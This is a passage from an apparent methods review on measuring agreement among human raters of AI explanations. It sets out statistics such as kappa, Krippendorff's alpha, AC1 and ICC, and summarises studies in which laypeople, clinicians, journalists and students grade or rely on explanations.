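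Nominal alpha for the same grades is only 0.36 because it treats all disagreements as equally large. Ordinal alpha is 0.78. It measures the distance between two grades by counting every use of those grades and any grades between them, subtracting half the uses of the two end grades, and squaring the result. The distance from 4 to 5 is 4.5², but the distance from 1 to 2 is only 2.5², because these raters used the higher grades more. Interval alpha assumes that the steps between grades are equal, which nobody has shown for star ratings, so ordinal alpha is the safer choice when the two differ.

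Alpha also works when some grades are missing. Krippendorff's main example has four raters and twelve items, with seven of the 48 grades missing. Alpha is 0.743 with nominal distances, 0.815 with ordinal and 0.849 with interval. The calculation weights each pair of grades according to the number of grades its item received, so that every grade counts once. It excludes items with only one grade, since there is no second grade to compare. If one rater grades 900 explanations and three raters grade another 100, alpha measures agreement only on the 100.

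Missing grades can still bias alpha if they are not missing at random, as when only disputed explanations go to a third rater. Suppose the first two raters disagree on 200 of 1,000 explanations, and passes and fails are equally common. Their alpha is 0.60, and adding the third rater's grades raises it to about 0.64. As with percent agreement, using only the first two grades avoids this bias.

The range of items has a much larger effect. If the team had graded only explanations A, C and E, all of them good, interval alpha would be −0.14. The grades for those three are unchanged, but the explanations differ so little in quality that one-point disagreements are as large as the differences the raters are trying to detect. An alpha from a mixture of terrible and excellent explanations therefore doesn't apply to a set of similar ones, such as the outputs of two strong models.

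### The problem of skewed grades

The same effect causes a long-running dispute about pass/fail grades. Suppose two raters grade 100 explanations. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, with each rater passing 5 that the other fails. They agree on 90% of the explanations. Each rater passes 90%, so Pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If both had passed 45 and both had failed 45, with the same 10 splits, kappa would be 0.80.

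Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards this drop as a fault in kappa and proposes another coefficient, AC1. It uses the kappa formula with a different Pₑ, where q is the number of possible grades:

Pₑ = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1)

Gwet assumes that raters guess only some of the time, so only some of their agreements can be due to luck. When there are two possible grades, Gwet calculates the probability of a lucky agreement by multiplying the probability that at least one rater guessed by one half, the probability that they then agree. Nobody can observe guessing, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the grades are spread, treating a more even split as a sign of more guessing.

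| | 85 pass, 5 fail, 10 split | 45 pass, 45 fail, 10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated grades in which 95% of items belonged to one category. When each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa was on average between 32% and 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. AC1 also varied much less across repeated samples of 100 items, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with about 0.16 for kappa. Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is better than kappa for unordered categories.

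However, the simulation assumes Gwet's own account of how raters behave, in which they either know the right answer or toss a fair coin. A bored rater is more likely to pass everything that looks fluent. Suppose two raters never read the explanations and each pass 90% at random. They will agree on about 82%. Kappa will be about 0, which is correct because they agree only by chance, but AC1 will be about 0.78.

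Artstein and Poesio defend low kappas on skewed data. They argue that reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, and that skewed data test this mainly through the rare category. They show that when the rare grade and disagreements are both uncommon, kappa is close to the share of explanations given the rare grade by one rater that also got it from the other. In the example above, each rater failed ten explanations, and the other rater also failed five of those ten. That share is 50%, close to the exact kappa of 0.44.

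In one of Gwet's examples, two raters look for a trait in 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them. Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet finds counterintuitive, while AC1 is 0.94. But all the agreements are on people with the trait. For each of the other seven people, one rater marked the trait as present and the other marked it as absent. If those seven were explanations with dangerous errors, an agreement score of 0.94 would be badly misleading.

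The same problem occurred in *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), where pairs of instructors graded students' research proposals and peer reviews rather than model explanations. For the reviews, agreement with partial credit for near misses averaged 0.89, but alpha averaged 0.13. For the proposals, the figures were 0.79 and 0.20. Zyska and colleagues put more weight on the higher figures because, on several criteria, one grade covered over 90% of cases. But those figures aren't corrected for chance, so they can't show that the instructors could tell a good review from a weak one. Skew also doesn't fully explain the low alphas, since even the agreement with partial credit was only 0.62 on the methodology of proposals.

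For most studies of explanations, kappa or alpha is the better main figure, because the purpose of grading is usually to find the bad ones. AC1 is reasonable as a second figure if the team also publishes the table of joint grades. With only five shared fails, no coefficient can provide much information about how well raters recognize bad explanations. A better remedy is to include more suspected failures in the sample used to measure agreement and to disclose this in the report, since the resulting kappa describes that sample.

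### Dividing the variation into parts

Coefficients such as alpha give one number for all disagreement, whatever its source. Variance decomposition splits the variation in numerical grades into three parts:

- **Items**: some explanations get higher grades than others from everyone.
- **Leniency**: some raters give higher grades than others to everything.
- **The rest**: a rater reacts to a particular explanation in an unusual way, or simply makes a slip.

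Suppose one rater gives four explanations 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter rater gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. They never give the same explanation the same grade, so percent agreement is zero, but they rank the explanations identically. The variance is 1.67 for differences between explanations, 0.5 for differences in leniency and 0 for the rest, so the shares are 77%, 23% and 0%.

The intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) is the items' share of the total, here 0.77. The "2" refers to a design in which a random sample of raters from a larger pool grades every item, and the "1" means that the result applies to a single rater's grade. ICC(2,k) applies to the average of k raters:

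ICC(2,1) = items / (items + leniency + rest)

ICC(2,k) = items / (items + (leniency + rest) / k)

Software usually estimates both from mean squares, the quantities in an analysis of variance. With n items and k raters, M is k times the variance of the items' average grades, R is n times the variance of the raters' averages, and E is the mean square of what remains:

ICC(2,1) = (M − E) / (M + (k − 1)E + k(R − E) / n)

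ICC(2,k) = (M − E) / (M + (R − E) / n)

If the three raters are listed in the same order for all five explanations, M is 4.5, R is 0.067 and E is 0.4, which gives an ICC(2,1) of 0.80 and an ICC(2,3) of 0.92. The table compares all the measures on these fifteen grades.

| Measure | Result | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.53 | A plain description |
| Cohen's kappa, first two raters | 0.44 | Two raters, unordered grades |
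| Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 | A fixed number of raters per item, unordered grades |
| AC1 | 0.44 | Unordered, skewed grades, beside another measure |
| Nominal alpha | 0.36 | Unordered grades, some missing |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.78 | Ranked grades, some missing |
| Interval alpha | 0.78 | Numerical grades, some missing |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.80 | One rater's numerical grade |
| ICC(2,3) | 0.92 | The average of three raters |

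A study of these explanations could correctly report both "agreement of 0.32" and "reliability of 0.92", so a coefficient is almost useless without its full name. Fleiss' kappa and nominal alpha differ because alpha corrects for small samples, and the difference disappears in larger ones.

Differences in leniency don't matter if every rater grades every explanation and the team only wants a ranking. They become a problem when a platform gives different explanations to different raters, because a 3 from a strict rater may mean the same as a 4 from a generous one. The formulas above don't apply directly to that design, so researchers use a mixed model, a kind of regression that can estimate each rater's leniency from partly overlapping assignments.

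Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, fitted a mixed model to 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment recorded whether an AI answer to a health question met one criterion, so the physicians were grading answers rather than explanations. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% that neither explained. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or generous physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

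The 81.8% includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement, because the model has no separate term for the individual answer. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so two judgments picked at random would differ about 35% of the time. Two judgments of the same answer on the same criterion differed about 22% of the time. Dividing the second rate by the first, as alpha does, gives a rough estimate that disagreement explains about 60% of the variance and the cases themselves a little under 40%.

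If each rater grades each explanation only once, even a complete decomposition can't distinguish a considered but unusual opinion from a slip. Telling them apart requires some raters to grade the same explanation again after enough time to forget their first grade. A rater should repeat a grade that reflects a considered opinion, but usually won't repeat a slip.

### The reliability of an average

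When a team plans to average its grades, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average from the reliability of one rater. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has:

rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.15 and five raters, the formula gives 0.75 / 1.6, or 0.47. It works because averaging k grades per item keeps the variance between items the same and divides the remaining variance by k. If differences between items account for 15% of the variance in single grades, averaging five grades reduces the other 85% to 17% of the original total. The items' share is then 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.17), which is again 0.47.

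Adding raters raises reliability quickly at first and then more slowly. If one rater has a reliability of 0.15, ten raters would reach 0.64, and it would take 23 to reach 0.80. If a clearer rubric raised the reliability of one rater to 0.45, five raters would reach 0.80, probably at a much lower cost.

The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and about equally precise, that their errors are independent, and that they all grade the same property. Errors that all raters share count as differences between items, so they raise the predicted reliability. Suppose half of the apparent variance in quality between explanations comes from a shared preference for long ones, and length is unrelated to quality. With enough raters, the reliability of the average score approaches 1, but the correlation between that score and true quality can't rise above about 0.71.

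The average also depends on who the raters are. A project with more arithmetic teachers would get a different average for the explanation of 36 + 59, no matter how reliable each rater was.

A high reliability for the average of several grades doesn't apply to items with only one grade. If a team collects five grades for each explanation in a sample of 100 and one grade for each of the other 900, the five-rater reliability applies only to the sample. The grades for the other 900 have the reliability of a single rater, which is 0.15 in this example.

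### Cut-offs and margins of error

Researchers often compare a coefficient with a fixed threshold, most commonly 0.40, 0.67 or 0.80. Artstein and Poesio trace the origins of these numbers. In 1977 Landis and Koch proposed labels for ranges of kappa, including "moderate" for 0.4 to 0.6 and "substantial" for 0.6 to 0.8, and many medical researchers accept values above 0.4. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested 0.8 for good reliability and 0.67 for tentative conclusions. By 2004 he considered even 0.8 "a pretty low standard", and according to a 2002 textbook, only 0.90 would satisfy everyone.

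Nobody derived these cut-offs from the harm that unreliable grades cause. Artstein and Poesio found that annotations in their own language projects were of reasonable quality only when reliability was above 0.8, but they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose. They also describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which a program learned well from unreliable labels if the errors were random, and badly from quite reliable labels if the errors followed a pattern. The right standard therefore depends on what the grades are for. A reliability of 0.5 may be enough to compare two models' average grades over thousands of explanations, but would be far too low for deciding whether to show a particular explanation to a patient.

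Cut-offs also don't account for how common each grade is. In the pass/fail example, ten disagreements give a kappa that meets the 0.80 standard when passes and fails are equally common, but is just above 0.40 when fails are rare.

The margin of error often covers several of the labels. By the large-sample formula that Gwet gives, the kappa of 0.44 from 100 explanations has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.73, which runs from "slight" to "substantial". The interval for the kappa of 0.80 is narrower, at about 0.68 to 0.92. Testing whether kappa is greater than zero is much less useful than reporting the interval, because the test shows only that the raters agreed more than they would by chance, and people who pay for grading expect far more agreement than that.

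Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping to find a confidence interval for alpha. A computer draws many new samples of items from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates alpha for each one. The spread of the results gives the interval.

Most confidence intervals for agreement cover only part of the uncertainty. Gwet (2008) points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that earlier methods accounted for the sampling of items but not of raters. If three physicians grade 1,000 explanations, the interval will be narrow, but it describes only those three physicians, and another three might agree much less.

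### Grades before discussion, and comments after coding

All of these measures require raters to work independently. In Artstein and Poesio's summary, Krippendorff's conditions for a proper test call for at least three raters, chosen by stated criteria, who follow written instructions fixed in advance and don't consult one another. Raters who have worked together for years can fall short of independence even if they don't confer, because they may agree on the basis of shared knowledge that isn't in the rubric.

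Kappa can rise a lot if raters discuss their disagreements before it is calculated. Suppose the two raters with 85 shared passes and 5 shared fails talk through their ten splits and settle eight, four as passes and four as fails. Kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.89. The final grades may well be better, but the new kappa is evidence only that two people can reach agreement by talking, not of how far a new pair of raters would agree if they had only the rubric.

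Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2025), in *FinGrAct*, report an unusually high alpha of 0.863 for explanations of why a claim is false. Three master's students graded how well each explanation identified the errors in the claim, corrected them and gave supporting sources. High agreement is plausible because the students had a video demonstration and detailed examples, and much of the task was close to counting. But Eldifrawi and colleagues also describe settling significant disagreements through discussion and repeated changes to the guidelines, so the 0.863 may partly reflect those discussions. Calculating agreement from the grades given before any discussion avoids this doubt.

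Someone has to sort written comments into categories before a team can calculate agreement on them. The team can then use alpha to measure agreement on the categories, as Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) describe for open-ended responses in general. If two raters object to the unexplained carry, both comments get the code "missing reason", while "Too long" gets a different code.

Sorting the raters' comments into categories takes judgment, so two people should code them independently, without seeing the raters' grades, and the team should report how well the coders agree. If the coders often disagree, low agreement between the raters' criticisms may be due to inconsistent coding.

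Measured agreement also depends on what researchers choose to code. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations that different AI models gave for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. A language model matched the pieces of evidence in each pair of explanations, and two people checked its work. The explanations mostly cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, but they agreed less on which piece decided the verdict. Raters' comments could show the same pattern if every rater noticed the missing reason for carrying but only one lowered the grade because of it.

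A comment that makes several criticisms can have several codes. The simplest approach is to treat each code as a yes/no question and calculate alpha for each one, although skewed grades will then be a problem for rare criticisms. Alpha can also use a distance between whole sets of codes, so that two comments with one criticism in common count as a partial match. Several definitions of that distance are reasonable, and Artstein and Poesio warn that they give different alphas for the same data, so the team should choose one before it looks at the results.

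## Controlled comparisons of trained and untrained raters

Researchers can find out what training changes by showing the same material to people with different training and comparing the results. A high agreement coefficient isn't enough for a team to decide whom to hire, since laypeople may agree about a medical explanation because it reads well, rather than because they know the subject, as doctors may.

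Few controlled studies have compared how trained and untrained raters grade explanations. Most measure how well people make decisions after reading an explanation, which is only indirect evidence about grading. A rater's job is to look for faults, whereas someone making a diagnosis mainly wants an answer, and people can take advice even when they think the explanation is weak. However, a person who is often persuaded by wrong explanations would probably also grade them highly for correctness.

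### Laypeople and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with help from an AI system. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the AI's written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

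In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, once with the AI's prediction and once without. The AI was always right about ten and wrong about two. Laypeople were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it.

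Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. One gave only a prediction and a confidence level. Each of the other three also gave either a heat map of the important regions, similar images, or a text explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 model. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in laypeople's accuracy compared with no AI.

| Version | AI right | AI wrong |
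|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The prediction itself produced most of both effects. Compared with a bare prediction, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated this extra loss at 4.8 points, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

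One of the misleading explanations supported a diagnosis of melanoma with the words "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and this mole did look abnormal, but it wasn't melanoma. A layperson could compare the two halves and think the explanation fit, without knowing that some ordinary moles are also asymmetrical.

Three dermatologists in the study also graded every explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness and informativeness, but their agreement was only fair to moderate. When the AI was right, text had its clearest advantage over heat maps and similar images among explanations the dermatologists graded as poor. Laypeople therefore seem to have responded to something other than the quality the dermatologists saw. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or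 generic explanations more convincing.

The 153 physicians had the harder task of naming the condition themselves, with up to three guesses, from photographs that covered 34 conditions. Without the AI, their first guess was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and its wrong predictions made almost no difference to their accuracy.

This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because a wrong prediction can lower accuracy only when the physician would otherwise have been right. If a photograph shows Lyme disease and a physician switches from eczema to the AI's wrong suggestion, pityriasis rosea, the physician has followed the AI's mistake but accuracy doesn't change. The physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. At their average accuracy, they would have been right without the AI in about 44 of those cases, or about 11 for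 each version of the AI.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes the difference in task difficulty. Participants counted as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was an estimated 6.7 percentage points higher among the students (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But the deferential group also includes people who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer, so part of the gap may reflect the physicians' greater knowledge rather than greater caution.

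According to Columbia DBMI, Xu interprets this to mean that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people can treat the explanation as part of the evidence. If that is right, it also applies to grading, because a layperson grading a medical explanation for correctness has little besides the explanation itself to judge it by.

Text explanations also helped the physicians least. They raised the accuracy of the first guess by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for a prediction without an explanation, although a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. However, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the text than without the AI.

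### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

Medical training gave less protection in another experiment. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

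Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both. The order of these conditions was random, and the best-performing fifth of participants earned double pay. The text explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so they resembled what these clinicians read at work.

Across all the X-rays, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The text made them more likely to agree with the AI in general, and they accepted its suggestion 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

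Three radiologists had graded how much of each explanation was clinically correct. When the AI was wrong but its explanation had a fairly high grade, participants who read it were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation. An explanation can describe features of an X-ray accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. Raters who grade only whether its statements are true would miss this, so a rubric for medical explanations needs a separate question about whether those statements justify the conclusion.

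The clinicians also rated the explanations, which is closer to what raters do. About 78% ranked the text version first or second of the four, and text scored highest on all five qualities they rated. They thought the heat-map version was 17% less accurate than the text version, although both used the same predictions. These trained readers gave the best ratings to a kind of explanation that made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

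### Why the two medical studies differ

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. In the X-ray study, accepting a wrong suggestion always produced a wrong answer, so over-reliance lowered accuracy. In the skin study, a physician who accepted a wrong suggestion usually replaced one wrong answer with another. The physicians may therefore have relied on the AI as much as the X-ray readers did without any visible effect on their accuracy.

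Whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own may also matter. Participants in the X-ray study saw the AI's suggestion together with the image. In the skin study, Xu and colleagues had some physicians give their own diagnosis first and showed others the AI's answer first. Among physicians who received text explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, the largest increase for any version. Each combination of version and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to about four people. Still, it suggests that the physicians' apparent resistance depended partly on having already given their own answer.

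Specialty is a less likely explanation, because the physicians weren't dermatologists and the X-ray readers weren't radiologists. In the published version of *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), which did test specialists, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations, although 20 of them did worse. Among the 61 included in an analysis of experience, more experienced dermatologists gained neither more nor less than the others. But an average over all cases can hide over-reliance on the AI when it is wrong, as it did in the X-ray study.

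The X-ray study shows that general medical training doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by a persuasive explanation. It had no lay group, so it can't show whether laypeople would have done even worse. A team that hires doctors as raters could ask them to answer the medical question themselves before they read the model's explanation. No study here tested this precaution with grading, but it takes little time and gives raters their own answer to check the explanation against.

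### Journalists and crowd workers checking news

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, gave laypeople (406 crowd workers) and experts (27 journalists) the same task, which avoids the main problem of the skin study. Participants judged how truthful eight news items were, first alone and then with a simulated AI system designed to misjudge two of them. Each group saw either the AI's rating alone, the rating with highlighted passages and a readability label, or the rating with a free-text explanation. Humans wrote these explanations, partly to imitate what a good future fact-checking system might produce.

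The crowd workers' accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.82 with the AI, while the journalists' rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. Both groups followed the AI less on the two items it got wrong, but the journalists followed it much less than the crowd workers.

With free-text explanations, the gap between crowd workers and journalists shrank and was no longer statistically significant. However, only ten journalists saw this version, and with so few, even a large difference could fail to reach significance. The result also depends on the AI being right about six of the eight items. It shows that good advice can make up for a lack of training, but not that crowd workers can tell good advice from bad.

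Participants also rated how understandable and useful the explanations were and how much they trusted the AI. Without an explanation, crowd workers gave higher ratings than journalists on all three. With free text, the two groups' ratings were similar. Journalists were better at resisting the AI's mistakes, but this study provides no clear sign that they rated free-text explanations lower than crowd workers did, though ten journalists are too few to rule out a difference.

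Self-reported skill wasn't a good substitute for professional experience. Schmitt and colleagues asked participants how well they evaluate sources and search for information. Without the AI, crowd workers with high self-ratings were about as accurate as those with low ones, and less accurate than journalists with similar self-ratings. A platform may gain very little by selecting raters based on how good they say they are at checking facts.

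### When training misleads

Training can also lead people to see value in an explanation that isn't there. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, a study later published as *The Who in XAI* (2024), compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 crowd workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them:

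- One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language.
- One stated each move without a reason, as in "I will move right".
- One displayed only numbers.

The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was. But the display had no labels, and nobody told the participants what the numbers meant or which move each one belonged to. Even someone who knew the method couldn't have learned much from them.

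Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including understandability and intelligence. Overall, both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest, but they differed on the other two. The AI students had about twice the crowd workers' odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that gave numbers, and nearly nine times the odds for understandability. The students also ranked that robot above the one that made plain statements for intelligence, although neither gave reasons.

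Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, the students more so. The students had recently taken exams on the kind of algorithm that controlled the robots, so they probably recognized the form of the output and assumed it was meaningful. AI training may not account for the whole gap, because the students all came from a single university and the other group was made up of online workers.

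Many research teams recruit colleagues or students to grade explanations because these raters are easy to find. This experiment is a reason to be careful about using such raters when the explanations are for the public. A computer scientist may find an explanation full of probabilities clear and intelligent because it looks familiar, even if the intended readers can't use it.

### What experts and lay users look for

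Another way to compare raters is to ask them what a good answer should contain. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users wrote their own criteria. The lay users had previously had help from a nutrition professional or a tutor. Each person worked on three requests in one subject, such as diet advice for someone with Crohn's disease or an explanation of quadratic equations. They wrote criteria after reading each request, then revised them after seeing three models' replies. They did not grade anything, and most of the replies were advice or teaching rather than explanations of a model's own output.

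The experts added requirements that weren't in the request. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fiber. Another ruled out particular weight-loss diets after seeing a model recommend them. Dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about the safety of diets before seeing the replies and 2.0 afterwards, whereas lay users wrote none at either stage. Only the teachers wrote criteria about correct mathematical language. Lay users would probably not have penalized a reply for failing these criteria, because they didn't know to look for them.

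Lay users paid more attention to presentation from the start, asking for clear headings, bullet points, plain words and step-by-step explanations. Before they saw any replies, the lay users in the nutrition group wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual formatting, while the dietitians wrote none.

Experts sometimes wrote more criteria about clarity than lay users did, and lay users sometimes wrote more about content. After reading the replies, dietitians wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about making them understandable, compared with 1.8 for lay users. One dietitian wanted the replies to avoid the term "glycemic index". In mathematics, lay users wrote more criteria about pointing out a student's mistakes than teachers did, with an average of 1.8 over both stages compared with 0.8. Each group had only five people, so one participant who wrote many criteria could change any of these averages.

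Teachers and learners sometimes wanted different things from an explanation. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, so the student would finish that step before seeing the next. A lay user wanted the reply to go through the whole method from the beginning and point out where the student was. The lay user's version might well get a higher grade for clarity, but the teacher's might lead to more learning. Raters therefore need a rubric that specifies the explanation's purpose before they can judge whether it is complete.

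*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes specialists whose habits fit this pattern. They tested a system that answers questions about research papers, and they checked numbers, tables and figures against the paper. One noticed that an answer had missed that two states couldn't both occur. They also worried about believable fabrications that could mislead the public. The study had no lay group for comparison, and the specialists judged answers rather than explanations.

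### Screening, instructions and practice

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested screening workers by approval rate and changing the instructions, two ways to improve crowd work that cost less than hiring professionals. Their workers marked the words in a film review or commonsense question that supported a given answer, rather than grading prose. Researchers then used the marked words to judge automatic methods of highlighting important words.

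Chiang and Lee recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whose past approval rates were above 80%, 90% or 95%. They warned in the instructions that they would reject any submission with no words marked. On the commonsense questions, about 17% of submissions from the 80% group still had no words marked, compared with about 1.7% from the 95% group. But all three groups, and some workers with the platform's "Master" qualification, produced obviously bad work, such as marking only the first word or choosing punctuation at random. Requiring a high approval rate removes many careless workers, but it doesn't show that the rest can do a particular task.

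In the second experiment, Chiang and Lee hand-picked reliable workers after a ten-task trial, then varied the wording of the instructions. Some instructions vaguely asked for words that "support" the answer or are "critical" for predicting it, and some of these included examples. A more precise version told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

The precise instruction produced the highest agreement on film reviews. Examples didn't raise agreement, but they changed what people marked. Workers marked 45% of the words after seeing examples with long phrases, compared with 21% with the precise instruction. The advantage of the precise instruction mostly disappeared on the commonsense questions, where agreement was already quite high. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions were shorter and people share more common sense than taste in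 films.

The instructions changed which automatic method looked best. Chiang and Lee scored the same methods on the same reviews by their agreement with the workers' marks. Integrated Gradient scored highest, at 0.47, when compared with marks made under the precise instruction. When compared with marks made after the long-phrase examples, it scored 0.34 and fell behind two other methods. A study of explanations could be just as sensitive to its rubric, so two studies with different rubrics may rank the same models differently even if their raters are equally skilled.

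*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of raters. Its raters graded human-written free-text explanations for informativeness and clarity on a seven-point scale. The explanations covered logical reasoning, fact-checks of political claims, and reasons why a post was hateful. The team first tried crowd workers in the United States who had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. These workers agreed little with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.139.

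The team then hired seven graduate students. In a training session, the students saw explanations of low, moderate and high quality, and they had to get at least nine of ten test questions right before they could start. Three of them graded each of 300 explanations, and their alpha was 0.721. Each rating took about two minutes and cost 50 cents, so the improvement wasn't expensive.

This was a change of plan rather than a randomized experiment, and the two groups differed in education, training and testing all at once. ACORN's results suggest that education mattered less than preparation, since its crowd workers, who had been tested and had practiced, reached an alpha of 0.61 on their overall ratings. This comparison is rough because the explanations and scales were different. The students also learned a standard that the researchers had agreed on, and a different team might have taught another.

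Crowd workers can do well without extensive preparation if the question is narrow. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) used workers whom the team knew from earlier projects to judge whether explanations supplied background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer. The workers agreed with the researchers on 92 of 100 explanations. This figure isn't corrected for chance, but it suggests that some questions need careful reading more than specialist knowledge.

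### Matching raters to questions

The comparisons support using different raters for different questions about the same explanation.

| Question | Suitable raters | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Are its statements true? | Specialists in the subject | Fluent text can persuade them too |
| Do they justify the conclusion? | Specialists who have first answered the question themselves | True details can support a wrong answer |
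| Does it leave out anything necessary? | Experts who teach or advise the intended readers | They may want more detail than readers need |
| Which answer does it support? | Screened crowd workers with some practice | Careless reading |
| Is it easy to follow? | The intended readers | They may mistake fluency for understanding |
| Is it convincing? | The intended readers | A false explanation may get a high grade |
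| Does it report what produced the answer? | None, from the text alone | Raters will grade plausibility instead |

The case for using experts is strongest for finding errors and omissions. Journalists were better at resisting false ratings, and dietitians had safety concerns that never occurred to lay users. The case against asking experts about clarity is weaker. The AI students liked unlabelled numbers, which suggests that specialists can misjudge what other people will understand, but the dietitians wrote plenty of criteria about plain language. None of these studies asked experts to predict how well lay readers would understand an explanation and then tested those readers. Until a study does this, it is safer to ask lay readers whether an explanation is clear.

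Even the intended readers can't always tell whether they have understood, so it is better to measure clarity by asking them a question they can answer only if they followed the explanation. For the explanation of 36 + 59, a teacher could judge whether it should mention place value, and children who have just read it could try 47 + 38. If they get 75, they have probably forgotten to carry the 1, even if they gave the explanation a 5 for clarity.

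A team can also keep the experts' and readers' grades separate instead of averaging them. Suppose doctors give a medical explanation a 2 for correctness and patients give it a 5 for plausibility. The average of 3.5 looks acceptable, but this is the most dangerous kind of explanation in the set because it is wrong and patients are likely to believe it.

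## How far professionals agree with one another

Keeping doctors' grades separate from patients' grades helps only if one doctor's grade is a good guide to another's. Researchers can check this by having several people from the same profession grade the same text. Most of these panels have graded AI-written answers or advice, and only a few have graded explanations. Their agreement ranges from barely above chance to fairly high, and seems to depend more on the question than on the raters' qualifications.

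### Pathologists and clinicians grading explanations

In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues, 2026), Japanese hospital specialists graded explanations of diagnoses. A pathologist chose 23 cases that had needed many antibody stains to identify the tissue, and seven open-source models explained each case for a doctor starting specialist training. The models were explaining a human pathologist's diagnosis rather than their own output, but the grading task is much the same.

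Five board-certified pathologists and three clinicians graded every explanation from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. A 5 meant a resident could use the explanation as it stood, and a 4 meant it needed minor rewording. A 3 meant it was mostly acceptable medically but needed changes to its structure or examples. A 2 meant it had important medical errors or needed major revision, and a 1 meant it didn't work as an explanation.

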